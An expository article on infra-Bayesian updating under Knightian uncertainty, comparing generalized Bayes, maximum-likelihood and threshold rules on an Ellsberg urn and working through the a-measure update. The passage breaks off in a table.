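# Infra-Bayesian updating and dynamic consistency under Knightian uncertainty

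## Choosing with a set of probabilities

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of belief and decision for agents that cannot assign a single probability to everything that matters to them. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, who writes as Diffractor, published its founding posts in 2020. An infra-Bayesian agent holds a set of probability distributions, rather than the single one a Bayesian agent holds, and rates each option by its lowest expected payoff across the set. Economists and statisticians had worked with such sets for decades and found them awkward to update. An agent that conditions its set in the most obvious way can make a plan for a situation and then prefer to do something else when that situation arises. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Diffractor, 2020) sets three requirements for the new theory, the first being an update rule that prevents this.

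A problem in machine learning motivated infra-Bayesianism. Standard guarantees for a learning agent often assume that one of its hypotheses describes the environment perfectly. This assumption fails when the environment is the whole world, since the world contains the agent and perhaps other agents that are more complex. Kosoy and Appel therefore let a hypothesis describe only part of what will happen. For example, the hypothesis "every other bit is a 0" settles half of a stream of bits and leaves the rest open, so a whole set of distributions fits it. Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which the 2020 post now recommends as an introduction, traces the theory to Kosoy's AI alignment research agenda. The difficulty with updating is older than that agenda, and an example with an urn shows it.

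### Sets of distributions and their worst cases

Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, use an urn example that goes back to Daniel Ellsberg. The urn holds 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the other 80 are red or yellow in a proportion unknown to the agent. The agent knows that a ball drawn at random has a 1/3 chance of being black, but has no such number for red. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, proposed the word "risk" for measurable uncertainty and "uncertainty" for the unmeasurable kind. Knightian uncertainty, which economists also call ambiguity, is uncertainty to which the agent attaches no single probability.

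Write a distribution over the colours as a triple, in the order black, red, yellow. Hanany and Klibanoff's agent holds the set C of all triples

(1/3, α, 2/3 − α), with α between 1/4 and 5/12.

This agent takes into account any number of red balls from 30 to 50. The urn's description allows any number from 0 to 80, so the narrower range, which treats red and yellow alike, is an assumption about this agent.

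C is a credal set, meaning a closed, convex set of probability distributions that represents an agent's uncertainty. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) credits the name to Levi and the general theory of such sets to Walley. "Closed" means that the set includes its boundary (here the end points 1/4 and 5/12), which ensures that a lowest expected payoff exists. "Convex" means that the set contains every mixture of any two of its members. Requiring convexity makes no difference if the agent looks only at worst cases, because the expected payoff under a mixture lies between the expected payoffs under the distributions being mixed, so it is never lower than both. For the urn, it is therefore enough to check the two end points.

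Knightian uncertainty differs from having a probability about probabilities. If a fair coin had decided whether 30 or 50 red balls went into the urn, the agent could average 1/4 and 5/12 to get 1/3 for red, and consider red and black equally good bets. Without the coin, it has no weights to average with. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in a small working agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. The agent mixes its hypotheses by their prior weights when it has them, and otherwise pools the hypotheses and goes by the worst one.

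Let p(f) be the expected payoff of an option f under a distribution p. The worst-case expectation of f is the minimum of p(f) over all p in the set, and the maximin rule picks the option for which this minimum is largest. The minimum is taken over distributions, not over outcomes. A bet on black and a bet on red can both pay nothing, but the rule picks black because its guaranteed chance of winning is 1/3, compared with 1/4 for red.

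There are two arguments for judging options by the worst case. The first is based on how people bet. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) cites evidence that people systematically depart from Bayesian choice when one urn has a known composition and another does not. If nothing distinguishes the two colours in the unknown urn, a single prior has to give each of them 50%, as in an urn known to be half and half, so it cannot explain a preference for the known urn. A set of distributions can. The second argument is axiomatic. In *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) list conditions on an agent's preferences that are together equivalent to ranking options by minimum expected utility over a closed, convex set of distributions. Most of the conditions are familiar, such as transitivity, and the result depends mainly on two others.

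Uncertainty aversion is the condition that an agent indifferent between two options likes a coin toss between them at least as much as either one. In the urn example, a bet on red and a bet on yellow are each worth 1/4 in the worst case. An agent that lets a fair coin choose between them wins with probability 1/2 on each of the eighty non-black balls, whatever their colours, so the coin toss is worth 1/3. Certainty-independence is the condition that mixing each of two options with the same sure payoff does not change their ranking. It is deliberately weaker than the corresponding axiom of ordinary expected utility, which preserves the ranking when the agent mixes both options with any third option. Under the maximin rule, mixing both options with the same uncertain option can reverse their ranking, and these reversals cause the trouble with plans.

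### The urn with news in the middle

In the dynamic version of the problem, the agent learns whether the ball is yellow before it bets. An event is a set of possible outcomes, and an observation tells the agent that one such event has occurred. If the ball is not yellow, the event is {black, red}, and the agent bets on one of these two colours, winning 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the ball is yellow, the agent has no choice to make and receives a payoff that the rules fixed beforehand. A plan, or policy, specifies in advance what the agent will do after each possible observation. The agent therefore has only two plans, to bet on black or to bet on red.

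Hanany and Klibanoff compare the case where yellow pays 0 with the case where it pays 1.

| Yellow pays | Plan | Payoffs (black, red, yellow) | Expected payoff at α | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | bet on black | (1, 0, 0) | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 0 | bet on red | (0, 1, 0) | α | 1/4 |
| 1 | bet on black | (1, 0, 1) | 1 − α | 7/12 |
| 1 | bet on red | (0, 1, 1) | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The best plan is black if yellow pays 0 and red if yellow pays 1. The payoff for yellow determines which plan is better, even though it is the same under both plans and the agent cannot influence it.

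The reason is that yellow hedges red. An urn with few red balls has many yellow ones, so when yellow pays 1, the red plan wins on eighty balls however they divide between the two colours. The black plan wins on the forty black balls plus the yellow ones, and in the worst case only thirty are yellow. For a yellow payoff y between 0 and 1, the black plan has a worst-case expected payoff of 1/3 + y/4, at α = 5/12, and the red plan has one of 1/4 + 5y/12, at α = 1/4. These are equal at y = 1/2, so the agent should plan on black when y is below 1/2 and on red when it is above.

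Now the agent hears that the ball is not yellow. Dynamic consistency means that a plan judged best in advance is still judged best after each observation it provided for. Hanany and Klibanoff require that, if the agent has chosen a plan and event E then occurs, the chosen plan ranks at least as high as every available plan that pays the same outside E. They limit the comparison to such plans because regret about not choosing one of the others need not be a sign of bad planning. Someone who has spread a fixed budget over bets on several events will wish, once one event has happened, that the whole budget had gone on that one.

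They also explain what an agent loses without the property. Suppose that yellow pays 1 and that the agent plans on red but would switch to black on hearing "not yellow". It then ends up with a package it valued in advance at 7/12 instead of one it valued at 2/3. At the start, such an agent would pay up to 1/12 not to hear the news, so free information would have negative value for it.

Consequentialism requires an agent choosing after an observation to ignore what would have happened had it observed something else. In the urn example, once the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, the two versions of the game look identical, since a correct bet pays 1 and a wrong one 0. A consequentialist agent must therefore make the same bet in both, although its best plans for them differ. Hanany and Klibanoff conclude that working backwards from the end of the decision tree, the usual method for such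 problems, rules out betting on black in one game and red in the other.

If an agent with these preferences conditions every distribution in C by Bayes' rule and then takes the worst case, it keeps consequentialism and bets on black in both games, which breaks its plan when yellow pays 1. The infra-Bayesian rule keeps the plan but gives up consequentialism, and whether this is the better choice is disputed. Both rules assume what Hanany and Klibanoff call reduction: the agent cares only about which payoff goes with which colour, not about when it receives information. They cite earlier results that an agent that satisfies reduction, consequentialism and some version of dynamic consistency, together with standard assumptions, must have a single prior and update it by Bayes' rule.

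### Why one distribution never meets this trouble

With a single distribution p, an expected payoff is a sum, and the sum splits. Take a plan f and an event E, and let g be what the plan pays outside E (the off-branch payoff). Then

p(f) = Σ p(s) f(s) over outcomes s in E, plus Σ p(s) g(s) over outcomes s outside E.

Let f′ be another plan with the same g outside E. The second sum is the same for both plans and drops out when one subtracts:

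p(f) − p(f′) = p(E) × [p(f | E) − p(f′ | E)],

where p(f | E) is the expected payoff of f after conditioning on E by Bayes' rule. As long as p(E) is above zero, the difference in advance and the difference after the news have the same sign. So the plan that was better remains better, and g never enters into it.

Suppose the agent is sure that 36 balls are red. Before any news, the expected payoff of betting on black is 1/3 − 3/10 = 1/30 higher than that of betting on red, whatever both bets pay on yellow. After the agent hears "not yellow", 76 balls remain possible, so black has probability 40/76 and red 36/76. The difference is now 1/19, and multiplying it by the 19/30 chance of hearing "not yellow" gives back 1/30. A Bayesian agent can therefore be a consequentialist without becoming dynamically inconsistent.

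The converse also holds. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, review the standard result that an agent which maximises expected utility both before and after a signal is dynamically consistent if and only if its later beliefs are the Bayesian ones. They credit the earliest formal statement to Ghirardato in 2002. For example, suppose the agent that is sure of 36 red balls comes to believe, on hearing "not yellow", that black has probability 0.6 (the Bayesian figure is 10/19, or about 0.53). Offer it a choice, should the ball not be yellow, between the bet on black and a sure 0.55. In advance the sure payment is worth 0.55 × 19/30, about 0.348, and the bet 0.333, so it plans to take the payment. After the news it values the bet at 0.6 and takes that instead. For any departure from Bayes' rule, one can construct a similar offer that makes the agent abandon its plan.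 Hanany and Klibanoff prove a version of the same uniqueness claim for update rules that do not vary with the options on offer. For a single prior, dynamic consistency is therefore a reason to use Bayes' rule.

### A minimum of sums

The argument breaks at its first step once the agent takes a minimum over a set. For each p the expected payoff still splits into a part from E and a part from outside E, but the distribution that makes one part small may make the other large. All one can say in general is that

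min [part from E + part from outside E] ≥ min [part from E] + min [part from outside E],

with equality only when some single distribution minimises both parts together.

When yellow pays 1, the red plan's expected payoff is α from {black, red} plus 2/3 − α from yellow, and each part is at least 1/4. The two minimums add up to 1/2, but no urn in the set attains both, because it would need 30 red balls and 30 yellow ones, and the two colours must total 80. The parts sum to 2/3 under every distribution, so the true worst case is 2/3. The black plan gets 1/3 from {black, red} under every distribution, so only its yellow part varies, and adding the separate minimums gives the correct worst case of 7/12. An agent that minimised each branch separately would therefore prefer black, at 7/12 against 1/2, even though red has the higher true worst case, at 2/3 against 7/12.

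Economists call a set of probabilities rectangular if the probabilities of the observations and the conditional probabilities after each observation can be chosen independently. For such a set, it is safe to find the worst case within each branch first and then the worst odds between the branches. C is not rectangular, because the number of yellow balls determines the number of red ones, and therefore the odds of red against black once yellow is ruled out.

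The news "not yellow" is evidence about α, because urns with fewer yellow balls make it more likely, but the same problem can arise when the news is not evidence about the environment. In an example by Diffractor, the agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and then says "heads" or "tails". It has Knightian uncertainty between two environments, Copy and Reverse Heads. In Copy, the agent gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In Reverse Heads, it gets 1/2 after tails whatever it says, and after heads it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". Heads has probability 1/2 in both environments, so seeing heads favours neither.

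Saying "tails" after tails can only help, so the question is what to say after heads. Always saying "tails" earns 1/2 in Copy and 3/4 in Reverse Heads, for a worst case of 1/2. Naming the side correctly earns 1 in Copy but only 1/4 in Reverse Heads, for a worst case of 1/4. Judged in advance, then, "tails" after heads is clearly better. But once the coin lands heads, an agent that considers only that branch sees two answers that each pay 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so it has no grounds to choose. The reason to prefer "tails" comes from the tails branch, where the plan earns more in Copy than in Reverse Heads. Losing after heads would therefore leave the agent with less in Reverse Heads than in Copy.

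Diffractor's first requirement is in one respect stricter than Hanany and Klibanoff's condition. If two policies differ only after some history, and the continuation of one looks better once the agent has updated on that history, that policy must also do better as seen from the start. This applies to every such pair of policies, whereas Hanany and Klibanoff's condition protects only the plan the agent actually chose. They also considered a condition this strong, and proved that no update rule can satisfy it for worst-case agents in general if the rule returns an ordinary set of distributions over the cases that remain open. A rule that meets the requirement therefore has to return more than probabilities, and the infra-Bayesian rule also records the value that the plan has secured on the branches that did not happen.

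## Conditioning every distribution, or only the likeliest ones

The update rules that economists and statisticians devised before infra-Bayesianism all return an ordinary set of distributions. Under most of them, an agent that observes an event E keeps some members of its credal set and conditions each by Bayes' rule to get its new set. *Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2009) calls any such rule a "classical update rule". The rules differ in which members the agent keeps. Hanany and Klibanoff devised some in which this depends on the agent's plan and the options it had. The better-known rules ignore what the plan pays outside E, so after "not yellow" each one leads to the same bet whether yellow pays 0 or 1. The best plans for those two games differ, so, as Hanany and Klibanoff observe, each of the well-known rules reverses the agent's choice in at least one of them.

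### Keeping every member

The generalized Bayes rule conditions every distribution in the agent's initial set. Economists more often call it full Bayesian updating, and some call it prior-by-prior updating.

Once the ball is known not to be yellow, only the 40 black balls and the red ones matter. Black has probability 40/70, or 4/7, if 30 balls are red, and 40/90, or 4/9, if 50 are red, so its probability lies in [4/9, 4/7] and red's in [3/7, 5/9]. In the worst case a bet on black is worth 4/9 (about 0.444) and a bet on red 3/7 (about 0.429), so the agent bets on black. This was its plan when yellow pays 0. When yellow pays 1, it had planned to bet on red, and switching to black lowers the worst-case value, as calculated before the draw, from 2/3 to 7/12.

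*A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Pires, 2002) identified the condition on preferences that leads to this rule. Suppose that after E the agent finds an option f as good as a sure payment x. Then, before learning whether E occurs, it should be indifferent between x and a package that pays f if E occurs and x if it does not. For the bet on black, x is 4/9. The package pays 1 on black, 0 on red and 4/9 on yellow. Its lowest expected payoff, which occurs when 50 balls are red and 30 yellow, is 1/3 + 1/4 × 4/9 = 4/9, as the condition requires.

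The proof is short if every member gives E a positive probability. Under a member p, the package is worth

p(E) × p(f | E) + (1 − p(E)) × x,

which is a weighted average of p(f | E) and x. This is at least x under every member exactly when p(f | E) is at least x under every member, and it equals x under some member exactly when that member's conditional expectation is x. So the package has a worst case of x only if x is the smallest conditional expectation in the set. The same holds for every option, and a closed, convex set is determined by the worst-case values it gives to all options, so the agent's new set must contain the Bayesian posteriors of all the old members and nothing else.

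The condition also explains why the agent prefers black. After the news, the agent values each bet as if yellow would have paid that bet's own conditional value, which is 4/9 for black and 3/7 for red. Both are below 1/2, the yellow payoff at which the best plan changes from black to red.

Bayes' rule does not apply to a member that gives E probability zero, because it would mean dividing by zero. Suppose the agent also considers such a member, an urn that contains only yellow balls, together with all mixtures of that urn with the others. One can try solving Pires's condition for x instead. Under the all-yellow urn the package is worth x whatever x is, and for any x between 0 and 4/9 it is worth at least x under the other members. Every number in that range is therefore a solution for the bet on black, and the agent's initial preferences only cap the bet's value at 4/9. Pires proves that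 in general the new set must contain the posteriors of all the members to which Bayes' rule applies, but may contain more. Walley's 1991 book on imprecise probabilities, the source of the name "generalized Bayes rule", deals with this gap by treating beliefs conditional on E as no less basic than initial beliefs. The agent specifies both, and they must cohere. Pires does much the same with preferences.

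Pires concedes that the rule can look extreme, since the agent keeps using distributions that made the observation very improbable. She argues that someone who judges options by their worst case is likely to be cautious here too, and would not reject a distribution without being sure it is wrong.

### Keeping only the likeliest members

Maximum-likelihood updating keeps only the members that gave the observation the highest probability. "Not yellow" has probability 7/12 if 30 balls are red and 3/4 if 50 are, so the agent keeps only the urn with 50 red balls. Black now has probability 4/9 and red 5/9, so the agent bets on red in both games. This matches its plan in the game where yellow pays 1. In the game where yellow pays 0, it planned to bet on black, which was worth 1/3 in advance, while red was worth 1/4. The loss of 1/12 equals the loss from generalized Bayes in the other game.

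The maximum-likelihood agent rules out 30 red balls after a single draw from the urn, although that draw favours 50 red balls over 30 by a likelihood ratio of only nine to seven. A Bayesian who had thought these two compositions equally likely would now give 50 red balls a probability of 9/16.

*Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1993) derived the rule from a condition like the one Pires later used, except that the agent imagines receiving the best possible outcome outside E. If f is as good as a sure x after E, then in advance "f on E, the best outcome otherwise" should be as good as "x on E, the best outcome otherwise". In the urn example, the bet on red is worth 5/9 after the news. If yellow pays 1, the bet's worst case in advance is 2/3. A payment of 5/9 on black and red, with 1 on yellow, has a worst case of 3/4 × 5/9 + 1/4, which is also 2/3. Gilboa and Schmeidler interpreted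 the condition as a form of pessimism, in which the agent is disappointed that E happened because it might otherwise have had the best prize. Under this condition, the agent bets after the news as it would have planned to bet if yellow paid 1.

This derivation covers only some credal sets. Cheng's *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs* (2019) gives a counterexample with three outcomes. The credal set contains all mixtures of the uniform distribution, an even split between the first and third outcomes, and an even split between the second and third. The agent learns that the third outcome has not occurred. Only the uniform distribution gave that event its highest probability, 2/3, so a bet that pays 1 on the first outcome is now worth the same as a sure 1/2. But if the third outcome is assigned a payoff of 1, the bet was worth 1/2 before the update, while a sure 1/2 on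 the first two outcomes was worth 2/3. Gilboa and Schmeidler's condition fails because a payoff of 1 on the third outcome is too small to make the uniform distribution, which gives that outcome the least weight, the worst one for the bet. The payoff would have to be at least 2. Cheng therefore replaces "the best outcome" with "any sufficiently good outcome", which works if payoffs have no upper limit. If an agent's rewards stop at 1, imagining the best outcome outside E can give a different update from keeping only the distributions that made E most likely.

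Gilboa and Schmeidler's result holds when the credal set is the core of a convex capacity. Let v(A) be the lowest probability that the set gives to an event A. The function v is a convex capacity if v(A) + v(B) never exceeds v(A or B) + v(A and B), and its core is the set of all distributions that give each event A at least v(A). For these credal sets, maximum-likelihood updating is equivalent to Dempster–Shafer conditioning, which comes from an older theory of evidence.

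The urn's set C meets this requirement. Dempster–Shafer theory attaches weights to sets of outcomes as well as to single outcomes. Here 40 balls count towards black, 30 towards red, 30 towards yellow, and 20 towards "red or yellow", because the agent doesn't know which they are. To condition on "not yellow", one deletes yellow from every set, discards any weight left on the empty set, and rescales the rest. The 20 undecided balls then all count towards red, which gives 50 red balls against 40 black, so red again has probability 5/9.

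### Starting from complete ignorance

The two rules differ most when the agent starts with no information. *Updating confidence in beliefs* (Hill 2022) considers a venture capitalist who knows nothing about a new drug, so she admits every cure rate from 0 to 1 and every distribution over cure rates. In a trial of 100 patients, 75 recover, and she must then judge how likely the next patient is to recover.

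Under generalized Bayes, she has learned practically nothing from the trial. Her set contains a distribution that puts probability 1 on a cure rate of 1/100, and conditioning doesn't change that, however improbable the distribution made the trial's results. The same is true of every other rate strictly between 0 and 1. The probability that the next patient recovers can therefore still be arbitrarily close to 0 or 1, and the worst-case value of a bet on recovery is zero, however many patients the trial included.

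Under maximum likelihood, she keeps only the cure rate of 0.75 and treats it as exact, whatever the size of the trial. If the trial had only one patient and that patient recovered, the most likely cure rate would be 1, so she would be certain that the next patient would recover too.

If the agent in the urn example were instead completely ignorant about the colours of the balls, and so admitted every triple of probabilities, the maximum-likelihood members after "not yellow" would be all those without yellow balls, in every proportion of black to red. Under either rule, the agent would then learn nothing about the proportion of black to red, because the news does not favour one proportion over another.

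### Rules between the extremes

An agent can also discard only those members that predicted the observation badly. Kovach (2022), in *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating*, has it keep a member p if

p(E) ≥ ρ × (the highest probability that any member gives to E),

for some ρ between 0 and 1, and then condition what is left. Setting ρ to 0 gives generalized Bayes and setting it to 1 gives maximum likelihood. Kovach's illustration is a saver with three economic forecasters, who gave probabilities of 5/12, 5/6 and 11/12 to the news that the economy is not growing. It seems odd to go on trusting the first as much as before, but also odd to trust only the third when the second did nearly as well. Any ρ between 5/11 and 10/11 drops the first and keeps the other two.

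In the drug trial, a threshold of 1/10 leaves the investor with cure rates from about 0.65 to 0.83. After one recovery, it would leave everything from 0.1 upwards. Epstein and Schneider used a rule of this type in 2007 to study learning over long periods, and Kovach gives axioms for it. One is a weak form of dynamic consistency: if "f on E, x otherwise" is at least as good as a sure x in advance, then f must be at least as good as x after E. The other requires an agent that keeps one distribution to keep every distribution in the set under which the observation was more probable.

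Cheng's own rule does not satisfy that second axiom, because it contracts the set instead of cutting it. The agent replaces each member with a mixture, which puts weight λ on a member that gave the observed event the highest probability and 1 − λ on the original, and then conditions the mixtures. Kovach compares the two rules on a triangular set. With λ = 1/2, the contraction drops a distribution that gave the event probability 0.8 and keeps one that gave it 0.65, because the result depends on the shape of the set as well as the likelihoods. In the drug trial, λ = 1/2 narrows the cure probability for the next patient to between about 0.73 and 0.77.

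On the urn, both rules drop the compositions with the fewest red balls, and the only difference is how many they drop.

| Rule | Red balls still considered | Worst case for black | Worst case for red | Broken plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized Bayes | 30 to 50 | 4/9 | 3/7 | red, where yellow pays 1 |
| Threshold, ρ = 0.9 | 41 to 50 | 4/9 | 41/81 | black, where yellow pays 0 |
| Contraction, λ = 1/2 | 40 to 50 | 4/9 | 1/2 | black, where yellow pays 0 |
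| Maximum likelihood | 50 | 4/9 | 5/9 | black, where yellow pays 0 |

The bet changes when the agent stops considering the possibility of fewer than 32 red balls, which happens at ρ = 4/5 or λ = 1/10. So a small departure from generalized Bayes is enough to change which plan the agent breaks. Cheng finds a similar sensitivity in economic models of persuasion, in which a sender designs the evidence a receiver will see. Other economists had built a scheme in which ambiguous messages help the sender, assuming that the receiver conditions every prior. If the receiver moves even slightly towards maximum likelihood, this scheme does worse than the best unambiguous one. However, Cheng constructs another scheme that does not depend on the receiver's rule.

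An intermediate rule can produce a preference that neither extreme produces. In another of Kovach's examples, with red, blue and yellow balls, the agent learns that the ball is not yellow. Bets on red and blue are each worth 1/4 under generalized Bayes and 1/2 under maximum likelihood, so the agent is indifferent between them under either rule. With ρ = 1/2, the bet on red is worth 3/10 and the bet on blue is worth 1/4, so the agent strictly prefers red.

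Discarding distributions also makes the order in which information arrives matter. Kovach takes four outcomes with probabilities (1/4, 1/4 − β, 1/4 + 2β, 1/4 − β), where β is unknown but lies between 0 and 1/8. If a maximum-likelihood agent learns at once that one of the first two outcomes has occurred, it sets β to 0 and gives them probability 1/2 each. If it first learns only that the fourth has not occurred, it sets β to 1/8. When it then learns that the third has not occurred either, it gives the first outcome probability 2/3, although it has the same information as in the first case. Of the rules in Kovach's family, only generalized Bayes is guaranteed to avoid this dependence on order.

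Hill doubts that an agent should use a single threshold. In his model the agent has a nested family of sets of distributions. Larger sets represent the few beliefs it holds with great confidence, and smaller sets represent more precise beliefs it holds with less confidence. Each level has its own threshold for p(E), which is lower for larger sets. After observing E, the agent drops the distributions below the threshold at each level and conditions the rest. If none remain at a level, the agent gives up the beliefs specific to that level and falls back on those it holds more confidently. The importance of a decision determines which level the agent uses. In the drug trial, Hill says, the data warrant high confidence that the cure rate is at least 0.25 but only limited confidence that it is at least 0.60.

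Generalized Bayes and maximum likelihood are the two ends of this scheme when the agent starts from the same set at every level. Hill concludes that the older rules mix what the agent infers from the evidence with how cautious it wants to be in the decision at hand. In the urn example, an agent following his scheme bets on black after "not yellow" if the stakes are high and on red if they are low, so the stakes determine which of the two games it gets wrong.

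Hill accepts such reversals. He thinks the case for dynamic consistency is strongest when the agent knows in advance exactly what it might learn, and much weaker when the observation is a surprise that casts doubt on its earlier model. After such a surprise, his rule departs from Bayes' rule even for an agent with precise beliefs. If the market crashes, an investor whose single model gave a crash almost no probability can replace that model with a wider set, whereas under the other rules he would condition the model and keep using it. This defence does not cover the urn, where the agent knew that it would hear either "yellow" or "not yellow" and planned for both.

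The experiments Hill reviews do not clearly favour one rule. In one, which used Ellsberg-style bets, the results supported generalized Bayes more than maximum likelihood. In another, on predicting stock values, people's sets of distributions shrank as they learned but did not become single distributions, which counts against maximum likelihood. In a third, subjects who were not Bayesian mostly followed a threshold rule.

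In *Robust Maximum Likelihood Updating*, Suleymanov (2025) uses likelihoods to update an agent that doesn't value options by their worst case. The agent has a set of distributions it cannot rule out and a best guess, the benchmark, which it uses alone to value options. When it observes E, it considers the members of the set that gave E the highest probability and picks the one whose posterior is closest to the benchmark's by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It then conditions that member on E to get its new benchmark. If every member gave E the same probability, as with "not black" in the urn, the agent conditions its old benchmark. It does the same if it begins in complete ignorance and counts every distribution over the outcomes as plausible, so in that case it behaves as an ordinary Bayesian.

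With the set C and a benchmark of 36 red balls, this agent initially prefers a bet on black to a bet on red, whatever yellow pays. After learning "not yellow", it moves its benchmark to 50 red balls and prefers red, which now has probability 5/9 against 4/9 for black. It breaks its plan in both games without ever taking a minimum, so selecting distributions by likelihood can by itself cause dynamic inconsistency. Suleymanov presents the model as a description of how people update, and cites an experiment in which about one in five ambiguity-neutral subjects violated dynamic consistency.

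If the set is rectangular, the choice between generalized Bayes, Kovach's thresholds and maximum likelihood makes no difference, as Kovach notes. Every conditional distribution then occurs together with every probability of the observation, so dropping the members that made the observation unlikely removes none of the posteriors. The urn's set is not rectangular, but a threshold that keeps only the distributions with at least 32 red balls makes black and red both worth 4/9. The agent is then indifferent and can follow its plan in either game. This depends on there being only two bets. Following Hanany and Klibanoff, if each game also has a third option that pays 0.55 whether the ball is black or red and leaves yellow's payoff as it was, the best plans are still black where yellow pays 0, at 1/3 against about 0.321 for the new option, and red where yellow pays 1, at 2/3 against 0.6625. With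 the same threshold, though, the agent prefers 0.55 to either bet after the news and abandons both plans. To keep both, it would have to value black at 0.55 or more after the news in one game and red at 0.55 or more in the other. No single set of distributions can give both values, because the lowest probabilities of black and red cannot add up to more than 1.

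## The infra-Bayesian update, step by step

An infra-Bayesian agent keeps both plans in the games with the extra 0.55 option. After "not yellow", it values a bet on black at 4/7 (about 0.571) if yellow would have paid 0, and a bet on red at 5/9 (about 0.556) if yellow would have paid 1. Both values exceed the sure 0.55, so it makes the planned bet in each game. The agent can hold different beliefs after the same news because its update rule depends on both the event E and the off-branch payoff g, which is what its plan pays outside E.

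### A measure and a number

Diffractor motivates the new kind of belief by looking at what ordinary conditioning discards. At the two ends of the urn's set, with 30 and 50 red balls, deleting yellow leaves the weights (1/3, 1/4) and (1/3, 5/12) on black and red. These add up to 7/12 and 3/4, the probabilities of "not yellow" under the two compositions. Generalized Bayes rescales each pair to add up to 1, so the agent's beliefs no longer reflect that "not yellow" was likelier with 50 red balls. An agent that leaves the weights as they are keeps this information. Such an assignment of non-negative weights, whose total need not be 1, is a measure.

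Measures alone are still not enough if the plan would have paid something on yellow. When yellow pays 1, the agent expected 5/12 from yellow balls if 30 balls were red, but only 1/4 if 50 were. This difference made red the better plan. The weights on black and red do not include these expected payoffs, so the agent stores them as separate numbers.

An a-measure (short for "affine measure") is a pair (m, b), where m is a measure and b is a number of at least 0. Its value for an option f is m(f) + b, where m(f) is the sum over outcomes of the weight times the payoff. The number b stores value that the agent has already secured elsewhere, so the agent gets it whatever f pays. An infra-Bayesian agent's belief is a set of a-measures, and the worst-case expectation of f is

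h(f) = the minimum of m(f) + b over all (m, b) in the set.

A credal set is the special case in which every m is a probability distribution and every b is 0. The urn's set C therefore becomes the set of all pairs ((1/3, α, 2/3 − α), 0), and h gives the same worst cases as before.

Kosoy and Appel call such a set an infradistribution if it is closed and convex, meets some technical conditions, and is normalized. Normalized means that an option that pays 0 in every case is worth 0, and one that pays 1 in every case is worth 1, so h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1. For a single probability distribution, h is linear, so an even mixture of two options is worth the average of their values. For an infradistribution in general, h is only concave, so the mixture is worth at least the average. This uncertainty aversion is why a coin toss between the red and yellow bets is worth more than either bet.

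Two different sets can give every option the same worst case, and so the same h. An agent's choices depend only on h, so Diffractor requires the theory to treat such sets as one hypothesis. In calculations, the agent can therefore discard any a-measure if another member of the set gives an equal or lower value for every option. For the same reason, one can state the update rule as an operation on either the set or h.

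### Cutting, storing, subtracting, dividing

The update has two stages. In the first, which Kosoy and Appel call the raw update, the agent restricts each measure to E and adds to b the payoff it expected outside E. In the second, the agent normalizes the result by subtracting the same number from every b, then dividing every measure and every b by another number. Here are the steps for the two ends of the urn's set when yellow pays 1.

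| Step | 30 red balls | 50 red balls |
|---|---|---|
| Before the news | ((1/3, 1/4, 5/12), 0) | ((1/3, 5/12, 1/4), 0) |
| Cut the measure down to black and red | ((1/3, 1/4), 0) | ((1/3, 5/12), 0) |
| Add the payoff expected from yellow to b | ((1/3, 1/4), 5/12) | ((1/3, 5/12), 1/4) |
| Subtract 1/4 from b | ((1/3, 1/4), 1/6) | ((1/3, 5/12), 0) |
| Divide by 3/4 | ((4/9, 1/3), 2/9) | ((4/9, 5/9), 0) |

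After the third row, a bet on black or on red has the same value under each pair as the whole plan had under the original distribution. For example, the bet on red is worth 1/4 + 5/12 = 2/3 under the first pair and 5/12 + 1/4 = 2/3 under the second, the same as the red plan before the draw. The raw update has only moved the yellow part from the measure to b.

The 1/4 in the next row is the largest amount that the agent can subtract from every b without making any of them negative. It is also the worst-case value of a plan that pays 0 on black and red and 1 on yellow, so the agent is sure of this much even if it loses its bet. A plan that pays 1 on every colour has value 1, and the 3/4 in the last row is the difference between these two values. Kosoy and Appel call this difference the probability of E relative to g.

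For the general formula, let h(f; g) be the worst-case expectation of a plan that pays f on E and g outside E. The relative probability of E is

D = h(1; g) − h(0; g),

and the update turns each a-measure (m, b) into

( m cut down to E, b + m(g outside E) − h(0; g) ), with both parts divided by D.

If one takes the minimum over the new set, the subtracted number and the divisor are the same for every member, so they come out of the minimum. The new worst-case expectation of an option f on E is therefore

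h_new(f) = [h(f; g) − h(0; g)] / D.

The second formula doesn't require listing any a-measures. In the game where yellow pays 1, the black plan was worth 7/12 before the draw and the red plan 2/3. Subtracting 1/4 and dividing by 3/4 gives 4/9 for black and 5/9 for red.

The a-measure formula has the advantage of showing what the agent now believes. The raw update is linear, so it maps straight lines to straight lines and, as Aryal and colleagues point out, creates no new corners. Their program stores and updates only the corners of the set that can affect a worst case. For the urn, there are never more than two such corners.

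Only one corner is left in this game. An option that pays r on red gets r/3 + 2/9 from red and b together under the first pair, and 5r/9 from red under the second. The first amount exceeds the second by 2/9 × (1 − r), which is never negative because payoffs do not exceed 1. The agent can therefore discard the first pair, leaving the ordinary distribution with black at 4/9 and red at 5/9.

The discarded pair equals the remaining one plus ((0, −2/9), 2/9), which has a negative weight on red. Kosoy and Appel therefore also work with pairs in which some weights are negative, provided that b is large enough to make up for them. Adding such a pair to a member of the set never lowers its value, so the agent can freely add the resulting pairs to the set or remove them. Diffractor compares the negative weights to negative probabilities in quantum mechanics, which appear in intermediate steps but not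 in the final results.

### Three payoffs for yellow

The next table gives the outcome for three values of the yellow payoff y. The last three columns give the worst-case expectations, after the news, of a bet on black, a bet on red, and a payment of 1/2 on both colours.

| Yellow pays | Relative probability | What remains of the set | Black | Red | 1/2 on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7/12 | ((4/7, 3/7), 0) | 4/7 | 3/7 | 1/2 |
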